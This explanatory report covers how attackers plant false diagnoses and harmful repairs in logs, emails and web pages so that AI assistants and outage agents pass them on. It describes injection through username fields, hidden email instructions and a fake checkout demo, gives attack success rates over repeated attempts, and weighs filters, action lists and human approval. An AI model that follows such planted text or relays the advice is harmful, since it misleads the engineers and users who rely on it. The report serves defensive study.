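The evidence of attacks during the airline and bank failures consists of warnings. Ryse Technology, a technical support firm in Austin, published *Fake Airline Customer Service Numbers After the AUS Ground Stop* the day after the ground stop, but gave no example of a passenger who had called one. Greenberg (2026) reports in *Tech outages give scammers cover, and advisors want clients ready* that financial advisers used the outages to coach clients on protecting their accounts. Some stranded passengers may well have called a scammer, since so many flights were cancelled and false numbers were already appearing in Google's AI results,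 but no confirmed case links the cancellations to those numbers.

No account of the November outages establishes that an assistant passed on false help. CyberSec24 notes that the Microsoft failure may also have affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant. An attacker who depends on an assistant to reach victims can lose that access during the outage he wants to exploit.

Such opportunities may become more frequent because researchers using AI are finding software flaws faster, and companies are hurrying to install the fixes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, reports that newly logged flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency fixes often go into essential systems within hours, without full testing. The director of national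 intelligence linked the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of work. Engineers who install urgent fixes every week may also be less surprised by one planted by an attacker.

### The case that little has changed

A sceptic can accept all the laboratory results and still doubt that assistants add much to the danger. A forged email only has to convince its reader, while hidden instructions have to get through an assistant first. Phishing was already the most common way in among the break-ins IBM studied in 2023, accounting for 30% of cases, so criminals had little need for a more complicated method.

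An emergency can also remove warning signs without AI. During the Microsoft outage, companies were using backup phone numbers and personal email addresses. The New Zealand Law Society suggested that lawyers could temporarily use Gmail, WhatsApp and text messages if they confirmed new contact details through a known phone number. Owens (2026) points out in *Banks warn scammers will exploit Microsoft Friday 13th outage* that a message announcing new contact details does not look unusual on such a day.

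Many victims don't look for warning signs anyway. Owens cites a survey in which 87% of scam victims had made no independent check before they discovered the fraud. Nearly one in three sensed danger but went ahead. These figures exclude people who avoided a scam by checking, so they don't show how often people check in general. But they suggest that a smoother message would have made little difference to many of the people who lost money.

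Even companies that sell protection against AI-themed attacks say the methods are old. Microsoft (2026) lists urgency, curiosity and impersonation of something familiar, and concludes that "what has changed is the wrapper". Published cases rarely combine an assistant, a real emergency and planted advice. Rivlin's call to the false cruise line number comes close, but he had time to question the man who answered. Huntress' customer only wanted to free up disk space, and the GhostJacking attacks took place in a laboratory.

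The sceptic is probably right about current losses. Based on the published evidence, staff who would install software for an unexpected caller are a more urgent problem for a company than text planted in its logs.

### What an assistant adds

The risk an assistant adds depends on what the person would have used instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary search shows a false airline number to 4% of travellers and a quarter of those call it. The scammer then gets calls from 1% of all travellers. If an assistant gives the false number to only 2% of travellers but 60% of those call it, the scammer gets calls from 1.2%. An assistant can therefore be more accurate than a search engine and still do more harm if people check its answers less.

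The evidence on how often people see false information is mixed. In NPR's test, assistants did better than ordinary search results, but AI summaries did worse. How people respond to a false answer matters just as much, and there are several reasons to expect them to trust an assistant more.

Barracuda's emails show one of these reasons. Ordinary phishing fails if the recipient distrusts the email and deletes or ignores it. Hidden instructions give the attacker a second chance, because the assistant can present the rejected request as its own recommendation. Its summary also omits the odd sender address and clumsy wording that made the recipient suspicious. Apollo Raines, who develops an AI tool for reviewing programs, told Arntz that people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". This is Raines's opinion, but it fits the experiments on over-reliance.

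An assistant can also combine a scammer's page with genuine ones. During the CrowdStrike outage, an administrator could check a website's address before downloading a repair from it. If an assistant had taken the repair from a scam site and the explanation around it from CrowdStrike's own pages, she would have read both in a single answer with nothing in the prose to tell them apart. A list of sources would have helped only if she opened the one the repair came from.

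A third advantage for the attacker is that an assistant can tailor the scam to what the user asks for. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes a demonstration in which a user asked an assistant to find a product on Amazon, and planted instructions led the assistant to create a fake checkout page for it, with fields for her password and card details. A scammer who sends the same email to thousands of people has to guess what each one wants, but this user had just told the assistant. The same method could presumably produce a fake rebooking form for a passenger whose flight has been cancelled, though Radware, which sells security products, reported only its own demonstration.

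For members of the public, these advantages mostly improve an old scam, but the change is larger for engineers. In 2024, criminals had to persuade an administrator to visit a fake website, open a file or believe a caller. In Pasquini and colleagues' trials, the harmful repair arrived through the company's own error records, and its own agent recommended it. Older scams have no close equivalent, although a forged message from a colleague can exploit some of the same trust.

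The best test would put people in the same emergency, give them identical false advice from an assistant, a web page or a person, and record how many acted on it. None of the experiments described so far did this. The closest is Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which GPT-5 was more persuasive than human volunteers. But GPT-5 and the volunteers chose their own arguments, so the gap could reflect differences in the arguments rather than the source.

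### What the counts miss

Different organisations see different parts of an attack. An email security company can find hidden instructions, but usually can't see whether an assistant followed them. The company that runs the assistant may have a record of the answer but not know what the user did next. A bank sees a payment to a scammer but has no reason to know that the victim got the scammer's phone number from an assistant. Someone would have to match these records to trace attacks from beginning to end and count them.

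Victims may be unable to fill the gap. A person who follows a false warning in an email summary will probably report only a fraudulent phone call, because the original email looks harmless. An engineer who installs a harmful fix may record the break-in that followed as malware, especially if the company no longer has the log from which the agent took its advice.

Companies also have reasons not to publish embarrassing mistakes, and the United States currently has no working independent federal board to investigate them. Hanson reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined the most serious incidents, has had no members since the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025. After the November outages, Microsoft wrote its own account of its failure, and the FAA is investigating the ground stop alongside L3Harris, the contractor whose work it has linked to the problem. Nothing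 suggests that planted advice played a part in either outage. If it did contribute to a future one, the public might find out only from the organisation that was deceived.

However, published cases may overstate the share of fraud that involves assistants, because security companies and journalists have more reason to describe a fraud involving AI than another forged invoice.

The lack of cases from November is some evidence that no large campaign reached people through assistants that week. Microsoft described the outage phishing within four days, but it filters its customers' email and could see the same false notice arriving at many organisations. Nobody has a comparable view of the answers that different companies' assistants gave to stranded passengers.

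## Which technical measures keep attackers' text out of the advice?

Defenses against planted text can work before the assistant reads the text, inside the model, or before the answer reaches a person or another system. Model developers build most of the defenses inside the model. The company that uses the assistant has to arrange the rest, and its options depend on whether the assistant needs to read the attacker's text to do its job.

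### Replacing outsiders' words

An outage agent seldom needs the text that outsiders can put into telemetry, so Pasquini and colleagues designed a filter, AIOpsShield, to replace it. A telemetry message about a failed login, for example, has the same wording every time, with gaps for details such as the time and the username. Once the company knows which gaps outsiders can fill, software can replace the contents of those gaps and leave the rest of the message alone.

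The company prepares the filter before it puts the agent into service:

1. A program explores the company's website and lists the places where a visitor can submit something, such as forms and page addresses. Engineers can add places that it missed.
2. The program submits a unique marker word in each place and causes errors on purpose, so that the marker ends up in the telemetry.
3. It searches the telemetry for the marker. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider could have put text.
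4. A language model writes a template for each kind of message that contained the marker. The template separates the fixed wording from the details, names each detail, and marks the ones an outsider can fill.

Suppose an intruder types a sentence into the username box on the online shop's login page. It blames the payment software for the failures and recommends a download site. The shop's log records the attempt as follows, with the brackets standing for his sentence:

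```
02:41:07 login failed: user "[false cause and harmful repair]"
not registered, client 203.0.113.7
```

AIOpsShield recognises the message from its fixed wording, takes out the username and passes this version to the agent:

```
02:41:07 login failed: user "Username-12"
not registered, client 203.0.113.7
```

The agent still receives the time of the failed login, the reason it failed, and the network address the request came from. A given value always gets the same label, so the agent can also tell whether 300 failed logins used one name or 300 different ones. An engineer can still read the original line in the log.

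The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the filter and the attack use the same software to find outsiders' fields. The filter therefore probably covered every field the attack could reach. A different attacker might find a field that both missed, such as one that enters the log only when a payment fails in an unusual way. No template would match a log message containing that field, so the message would reach the agent unchanged.

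Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely after a thorough search, since the company can read its own source code and an attacker usually can't. But a software update can add new messages, so the company would have to search again after each one. Outages often follow updates, so the filter could have gaps just when the company needs it. The researchers also recommend that people check the templates, because a language model wrote them. They acknowledge that some messages may have too little structure for any template to fit.

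The filter also doesn't cover other routes, such as support tickets and web pages. An agent that reads these can't replace everything outsiders wrote, because that is the text it needs to read.

Security investigations have the same difficulty. A wrong network setting causes the same failures whatever visitors type, but in a break-in, what they type may be the evidence. If an intruder enters database commands in a search box, the web address in the log records the attack. If the filter replaces that address with "Address-31", an agent could report that someone made a request but not that it was hostile. Analysts at eSentire asked their assistant about commands more than about anything else, and this filter would hide many of those commands.

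Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to work against security agents too, but they tested the defence only on outage agents. A SOC could let an agent count, group and date events using the labels, then have a person read the original wording. That would save analysts less time than letting the agent interpret the text.

### Detecting and labelling outside text

Another kind of filter blocks only text that looks like an attack. In both outage studies, commercial detectors missed nearly all the planted repair advice. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors, and the best, a research system called DataSentinel, caught 15% of it.

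In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) describe a security assistant they built with a filter in front of it. The filter is a separate request to a language model that checks whether a log entry only describes an attack or also contains instructions for the assistant. They tested it on 200 hostile entries and 1,000 harmless ones. The model recognised 25.0% of the hostile entries without the filter and 94.5% with it. The filter wrongly blocked one harmless entry (0.1%).

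The hostile entries explain much of the difference from DataSentinel's 15%. Koutidis and colleagues made them by inserting into log entries requests meant to make a model produce harmful material, taken from public collections. Such a request looks out of place in a log, whereas a false explanation for an outage looks like something an engineer would want to find there. The 94.5% is therefore weak evidence about planted repairs.

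A false alarm rate of 0.1% can also be a burden, because systems produce so many log entries. Suppose one entry in 10,000 contained planted text. Among a million entries, the filter would catch about 95 of the 100 planted ones and block about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten blocked entries would be an attack. Someone would have to review the blocked entries, because the assistant never sees them and could miss real evidence.

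Source labels avoid this loss by keeping the text and marking it as untrusted. Microsoft uses two versions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. One, called spotlighting, sets outside text apart from the user's request. It depends on the model treating the two differently, and similar warnings in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests worked only some of the time.

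The other, FIDES, uses information flow control, which keeps a label attached to data as a program works with it. Ordinary software then applies fixed rules to the labels, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In the online shop, the agent could read the intruder's sentence, but any repair it proposed afterwards would carry the "untrusted" label, and the software could refuse to install it. However, an outage agent reads outsiders' text in almost every log, so a strict rule could block nearly every repair, including the right one.

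### How well current models resist

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often.

Anthropic has published more detail about how the success of prompt injection attacks depends on the setting and the number of attempts. The table draws on two articles from The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and on two VentureBeat reports. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models against these attacks.

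| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strongest attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strongest attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strongest attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating programs on a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating programs on a screen | 200 | 78.6% |
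| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted programming task | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Programming, against an attacker who adapts | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but the true attack success rate in similar scenarios could be as high as about 2%.

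A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when attackers can retry. Against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, but in almost two-thirds of cases when the attacker could try 100 times. If attempts were independent, success would have reached 38% after ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because nearly all attempts fail in some situations, while in others an early attempt succeeds. Calculations that assume independence, like the one for 20 attempts on the online shop, therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of persistence.

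An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. If the 2.0% for Opus 5 held for attacks through logs, someone who made 15 attempts at each of 1,000 companies would succeed at about 20.

Developers add safeguards outside the model, such as programs that scan for attacks. For Opus 4.8, these reduced the success rate of single attempts in programming from 7.03% to 2.09%, a 70% cut, according to VentureBeat. For Opus 4.6, they reduced the success rate over 200 attempts at on-screen tasks from 78.6% to 57.1%, a 27% cut. The models and tasks differ, but the gap suggests that safeguards help less against an attacker who keeps trying.

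Later models have improved further. In the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic called the model its most robust to date on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. Small models matter too, because companies tend to use them for repetitive work such as sorting alerts. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress in one of these, Claude Haiku 5.5.

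Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that staff paste into the conversation themselves, as the analysts at eSentire did. Pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, which the model should normally follow. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, includes advice on handling pasted text, which companies building assistants on the model can apply.

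Testers who try harder also still find attacks that work. The security company PromptArmor tested models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which the company says no other known benchmark has managed.

Most of these tests measure whether hidden instructions can take over an assistant. But an error log that gives a false cause may contain no instructions, and a model that ignores every planted instruction could still treat that cause as true, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done in Shah's trials. Low injection success rates are therefore better evidence about whether attackers can take over an agent than about whether an assistant will pass on false advice.

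### A fixed list of actions

Koutidis and colleagues assumed that some planted text would get past both the filter and the model, so they also limited what the assistant could do. It can't write commands. It can only choose from six actions:

- Block a network address.
- Stop a running program.
- Quarantine a file.
- Delete a file.
- Disable a user account.
- Run a script that the company has prepared.

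The assistant names an action and a target, such as "block" and a network address. Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, and builds the command from a template. Finally, it checks the finished command for forbidden programs or suspicious characters. An attacker who controls the assistant's answer could still influence the choice of action and target, but couldn't add their own commands.

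The researchers tried this on three simulated break-ins, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions. When an intruder was guessing passwords, the assistant correctly proposed blocking the intruder's address 36 times, even after an alert with planted text. In another break-in, it correctly proposed stopping a program but named the wrong kind of target, which the format check would have rejected. In the third, it proposed blocking the intruder's address four times when it should have proposed disabling a stolen account. A person had to approve every action, and the researchers let none run.

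The format check doesn't verify that a target is the right one. A customer's network address has the same format as an intruder's, so if planted text led the assistant to propose blocking the customer, the proposal would pass. The person who approves the action would have to notice the mistake.

The list also restricts only the actions. The assistant's written analysis remains free text, so a fixed list is less effective against bad advice than against harmful actions by an agent. If the analysis recommends installing a program from the intruder's site, no command on the list will install it, but an engineer could follow the recommendation and install the program herself.

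Some advice can also come from a list. Blumenthal and Ray applied the same principle when they argued that Google should take phone numbers only from vetted business information. The assistant would work out which company the user meant, and a database would supply the number. Google restricts the answer more crudely when it removes links from log summaries.

### Showing sources

Knowing that an unknown visitor typed a planted repair into a username box may be enough for an engineer to reject it, and an assistant could show this next to its recommendation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose that companies record the source, author and age of every document an assistant retrieves. They also suggest checking the output of other programs for text that doesn't belong, such as a sentence in a field that should contain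 only "true" or "false". They propose these records for detecting and investigating attacks and do not test them, but an assistant could also use the records to show engineers where its advice came from.

Such a display would have to show the source of each claim, because a single list at the end would mix the outsider's text with the company's own data. Outage agents add correct details to a planted cause, and the respectable sources for those details would appear in the same list. Agents would also have to keep the source attached when they pass findings to one another, which did not happen in Tenet's demonstration with Sentry.

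Many assistants already give citations, but *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark for security agents, suggests that these often don't prove the claims they accompany. Agents investigated simulated break-ins by skilled intruders. Each agent started with three leads, two of which had nothing to do with the break-in, and searched the logs for more evidence. Its report had to cite specific log entries for every action it attributed to the intruder. Software then checked whether the cited entries proved that the action took place.

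When all the logs were available, about 70% of the provable actions took at least two entries to prove. For example, one entry may record that program number 4172 created a harmful file, while another shows which program had that number. A reader needs both to know which program created the file.

On average, the eleven models retrieved enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the actions that were provable from the logs, but cited enough to prove only 25.0%. For roughly four in ten of the actions they had enough evidence to prove, they either left the finding out or cited too little to support it.

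Many actions went uncited because the agent never found the evidence, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the citations were false. A finding with one missing entry may still be correct, but an analyst can't confirm it from the citations and has to search the logs herself.

The citations also changed when the researchers removed the network logs and kept only those from individual computers. The agents no longer cited proof for 35.5% of the actions they had previously proved, even though the remaining logs still contained it. Average coverage fell by only 1.6 percentage points because the agents newly proved other actions. Some of this change is probably ordinary variation, since an agent may cite different entries each time it investigates the same incident.

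Wang and colleagues planted no false text in the logs, so their results cover only accidental errors. The agents could cite only entries that their searches had returned, which prevents invented sources like the internet address that the university's agent made up. This restriction would not stop planted text, because an agent could accurately cite a log entry that the intruder had written. The citation would help the engineer only if she could see who wrote the entry.

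### When an assistant trusts another program

An assistant often relies on safety assessments from other software and may not check them. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on models that look for security flaws in code. They gave each model pairs of code samples, one flawed and one repaired, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely listed a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations and 16,572 answers.

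False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. The models tended to look for a check that was falsely reported missing, and to find it, but they seldom looked when told that everything was in order.

The analysts in Bono's trial were also prone to accepting false all-clears. If an assistant accepts one from another program and an analyst accepts it from the assistant, neither provides much of a check on the other.

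Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented the tool's assurances as claims to verify, improved results by 18 percentage points at first but failed on new code samples. A separate check worked better. For each note, the researchers used a new request to ask the model only whether the code supported that note. Before the model gave its verdict, they showed it which notes had failed this check. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model improved by about half as much, which could have been chance.

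The method works for code because the model can compare the note with the code itself. In an outage, the agent would have to check claims against a source the attacker can't write to. It can check a log entry about a program losing a permission by looking up the permission directly. A claim that an old version causes the errors is much harder to check, because no single setting records the cause.

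### What the measures cost

| Measure | Cost in usefulness | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsShield | Completed 17 of 36 repair and diagnosis runs, against 18 without it | Preparation before use, repeated when the software changes |
| Koutidis and colleagues' filter | Blocked 1 of 1,000 harmless entries | Median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds |
| Fixed list of actions | No repairs outside the list | 19 to 58 seconds from alert to proposed action, including the assistant's analysis |
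| Checking each note separately | No measured loss when the notes were true | An extra request to the model for every note |

AIOpsShield's loss of one run could easily be chance, but 36 runs are too few to rule out a larger loss. The faults in that test, such as a wrong network setting or a missing database account, were unrelated to what visitors typed. But some real outages begin when a customer enters text that crashes the program, such as a name with an unusual character. The agent would then see only a label in place of that text, and an engineer would have to find the cause in the original log.

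Koutidis and colleagues' filter is slow because a harmless request goes through three steps in sequence: a model checks the input, the assistant answers, and a model checks the answer for private data. The researchers ran it all on one desktop-class computer, so a company with better hardware would wait less. At their speed, checking 100 log entries one at a time would take about 24 minutes. They also tried screening entries with a smaller model first, which cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile entries caught fell to 58%. They consider the full filter fast enough when a person reviews each action anyway, but too slow for decisions such as whether to let someone log in.

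Restricting the assistant to a list of permitted actions adds little delay but rules out most of the repairs that outages need. The list suits break-ins, where blocking an address or an account is often the right response. It doesn't include installing an update or returning to an earlier version, and Koutidis and colleagues say such repairs would need a longer list or a person's approval.

A company could add a prepared script that returns a program to the last version its engineers approved, with ordinary software choosing the version. Planted text could still cause an unnecessary rollback, but it couldn't steer the rollback to a version with known flaws or add a new download site. Those were two of the three harmful repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' trials.

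## How can responders check advice without losing too much time?

Technical measures leave some corrupted advice for people to catch, but an engineer who stops to check a repair prolongs the outage. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c × t

where p is the chance that the advice is corrupted, d is the chance that the check reveals it, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, c is the cost of each minute of delay, and t is the number of minutes the check takes.

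Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the advice given during the online shop's outages is corrupted and a check catches 80% of it. A harmful repair would cost the shop $2,000,000, and each minute of delay costs $3,000. The expected saving from a check is 0.01 × 0.8 × $2,000,000 = $16,000, which covers about 5.3 minutes of delay. That is enough time to phone the colleague who looks after the payment software, but not to wait an hour for a specialist.

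Nobody knows p precisely, and an engineer can't do this arithmetic during an emergency, but her team can do it beforehand to decide which kinds of advice need which checks. Only added delay counts towards t, so a check that a colleague makes while she prepares the repair adds almost nothing to it.

Even a quick check wastes time if d is close to zero. Confirming the version number in a planted diagnosis reveals nothing, because the number is correct. Asking the same assistant whether it is sure may reveal little more, because it will probably consult the same log. Further checks are worth less than the first. If the first finds nothing, p falls to about 0.2%, and a second, equally good check is worth only about one more minute.

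### When to spend longer

The 1% could come from multiplying two other guesses, that an attacker causes one outage in ten and that he corrupts the assistant's advice in one in ten of those. If the engineer finds signs of an intruder, the chance that an attacker caused the outage rises to nearly 100% and p rises to about 10%, which justifies 53 minutes of checking. An attacker who starts the emergency can prepare a false explanation for the assistant to find, which nobody has done when a disk simply fails.

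But an intruder may also make delay more harmful. If each minute now does ten times as much damage, the limit is back to 5.3 minutes. NIST's incident-response guide warns that deliberately leaving an attacker active, for instance to watch him, can be dangerous because he may gain more access or reach other systems. The engineer can often avoid this conflict by isolating the affected system before checking the proposed repair.

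Irreversible steps deserve longer checks because L is larger. If the engineer can undo a wrong step within ten minutes and it does no lasting damage, L is only $30,000, which justifies about five seconds of checking. She may as well try the step and watch what happens. Deleting data deserves a longer check, and so does installing a program, even though she can remove it later, because an attacker's program may already have copied the company's passwords by then.

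### What prepared procedures would catch

NIST recommends written procedures for the most common incidents and for important tasks that a team may need urgently, such as rebuilding the main login system. It also recommends a preliminary review of each new report to verify that an incident has occurred. If an attacker fakes an outage with failed requests, that review could be as simple as placing a test order in the shop.

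The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends contact lists, reversible containment and approval for high-impact actions. A printed contact list also works when the company directory is down, and an intruder in the company's network can't edit it.

| Measure | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approved runbook | A repair or download source that nobody approved beforehand | A false diagnosis that leads to the wrong runbook |
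| Offline contact list | A false support number | An entry that has gone out of date |
| Out-of-band check | An invented approval, or instructions falsely attributed to a supplier | An error the other person shares |
| Second approver | A mistake by one tired engineer | A false report that both people read |
| Reversible containment first | Nothing directly, but it limits the damage while the team checks | An attacker who wants the system shut down |
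| Reading the raw record | Repair advice in a username field, or an attack that a summary left out | False text in a field where it looks normal |

The engineer has to open the runbook herself to check that a cited procedure exists. In Shah's trials, GPT-4o followed a planted command that cited an invented procedure number, and a person who sees such a number in a report might assume it is real.

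NIST also suggests deciding how long each containment measure should last, such as hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. An expiry time would help if the advice behind the measure was false, because someone would have to review the measure after the rush.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People tend to stay close to their first answer, so a responder might resist bad advice better if she wrote down her own diagnosis before reading the assistant's. Research on earlier AI systems partly supports this. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which committing to a judgement first, or waiting for the recommendation, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures of this kind did not reduce bias.

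Results with language models are less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%.

Deciding first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. A 57-second delay would cost the shop $2,850, so deciding first would have to raise the chance of catching corrupted advice by about 14 percentage points to cover that cost. The trial can't show whether it would, because nobody had corrupted the advice.

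The doctors who decided first gave the AI their diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A responder who decides first should keep her guess to herself until the assistant has answered, because otherwise its agreement is weak evidence that she is right.

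People often give up an answer when an AI model contradicts it, even after committing to it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test before they saw a model's advice. When the advice contradicted their answer, those who received it in its ordinary form switched to it 66% of the time if it was right and 56% if it was wrong. Another group saw the model's argument without its final answer. They switched to wrong advice only 37% of the time, but they also switched to correct advice less often (58%), though that second drop could be chance.

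In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested asking people questions about an AI's plan before they accepted its work. Among 214 participants, questions about the plan's hidden assumptions led to less over-reliance than questions about what would happen if a step changed, but neither kind was clearly better than asking no questions.

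A short, well-timed warning may help responders more than an added task. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. Without help, participants followed the recommendations it steered them toward 71.7% of the time. The rate fell to 53.7% when monitoring software warned them as it detected the manipulation. Among people who also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other two. Most participants (80%) never flagged a manipulative message themselves.

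An assistant could show a similar warning beside a suggested repair. But if the warning depended on detecting the attack, it would often not appear, because detectors missed most of the planted repair advice in the outage studies.

### Why explanations don't help much

An explanation gives the responder something to check, but it also makes a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. They agreed with its wrong answers 78.2% of the time when it gave no explanation and 82.8% when it gave one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, also found that written reasoning increased over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer presentations of AI advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct advice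 from incorrect advice.

Links to sources helped more, reducing agreement with wrong answers to 68.2% when they appeared without an explanation and to 76.9% when they appeared with one. People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). A responder can look for contradictions, but an attacker who prepares a false diagnosis will try to avoid them.

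Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they did not. Opening links was associated with about one extra minute per question. If the same figures applied in the shop, reading the sources at a p of 1% would save about $2,600 in expected losses but cost about $3,100. At a p of 10%, the savings would clearly exceed the cost. The true benefit could be smaller, because careful people may be more likely to open links, or larger in an outage, where a single look at the log may expose a planted repair.

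### Should a person approve every action?

Many companies rely on a person to approve each action before an agent takes it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, and half the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text led it to put the full invoice data in a file. The agent then asked to send the file to the auditor. The request looked harmless because the user had approved that recipient.

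| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

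Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the gain from the last step could be due to chance. With the shop's figures, moving from the short description to the stated consequence would save about $6,200 per request in expected losses and cost $845 in reading time. Reviewers would also refuse more safe repairs. If each of those refusals took ten minutes, they would add about $1,700 in costs, twice the cost of the reading.

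These volunteers saw an attack in every second request, which may have kept them alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to routine work. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

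Anthropic used these results to justify having software approve most actions in its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose shop is down. An engineer might do better, but a planted repair would be harder to recognise than a command chosen to look dangerous. The automated check might miss it for the same reason. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

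The figures also show how little a second approver can add. The automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. A second approver is more useful if she works differently from the first, for example by trying to explain the failure from the raw records before she reads the agent's report.

Reviewers become less reliable as they tire from handling more requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly for the first 25 requests and then gradually tires. When the reviewer had to judge every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. In another simulation, an attacker hid one harmful action among 50 harmless ones and succeeded 40% of the time if most routine actions went to the reviewer, but never if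 only about a quarter did. Turan assumed that reviewers tire rather than measuring it, although the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fits the assumption. During an outage, an attacker who can trigger alerts might also be able to fill the reviewer's queue.

Tired users may stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

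A convincing false diagnosis makes approval a weaker safeguard, even when the approver has time and experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Senior approvers are better than junior ones, but an assistant that is usually right can still mislead them.

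Companies increasingly favour fewer and better requests for human approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends letting low-risk actions run, requiring approval for risky ones, forbidding some entirely, and making mistakes easy to undo. A fixed list of permitted actions can also reduce the number of approval requests.

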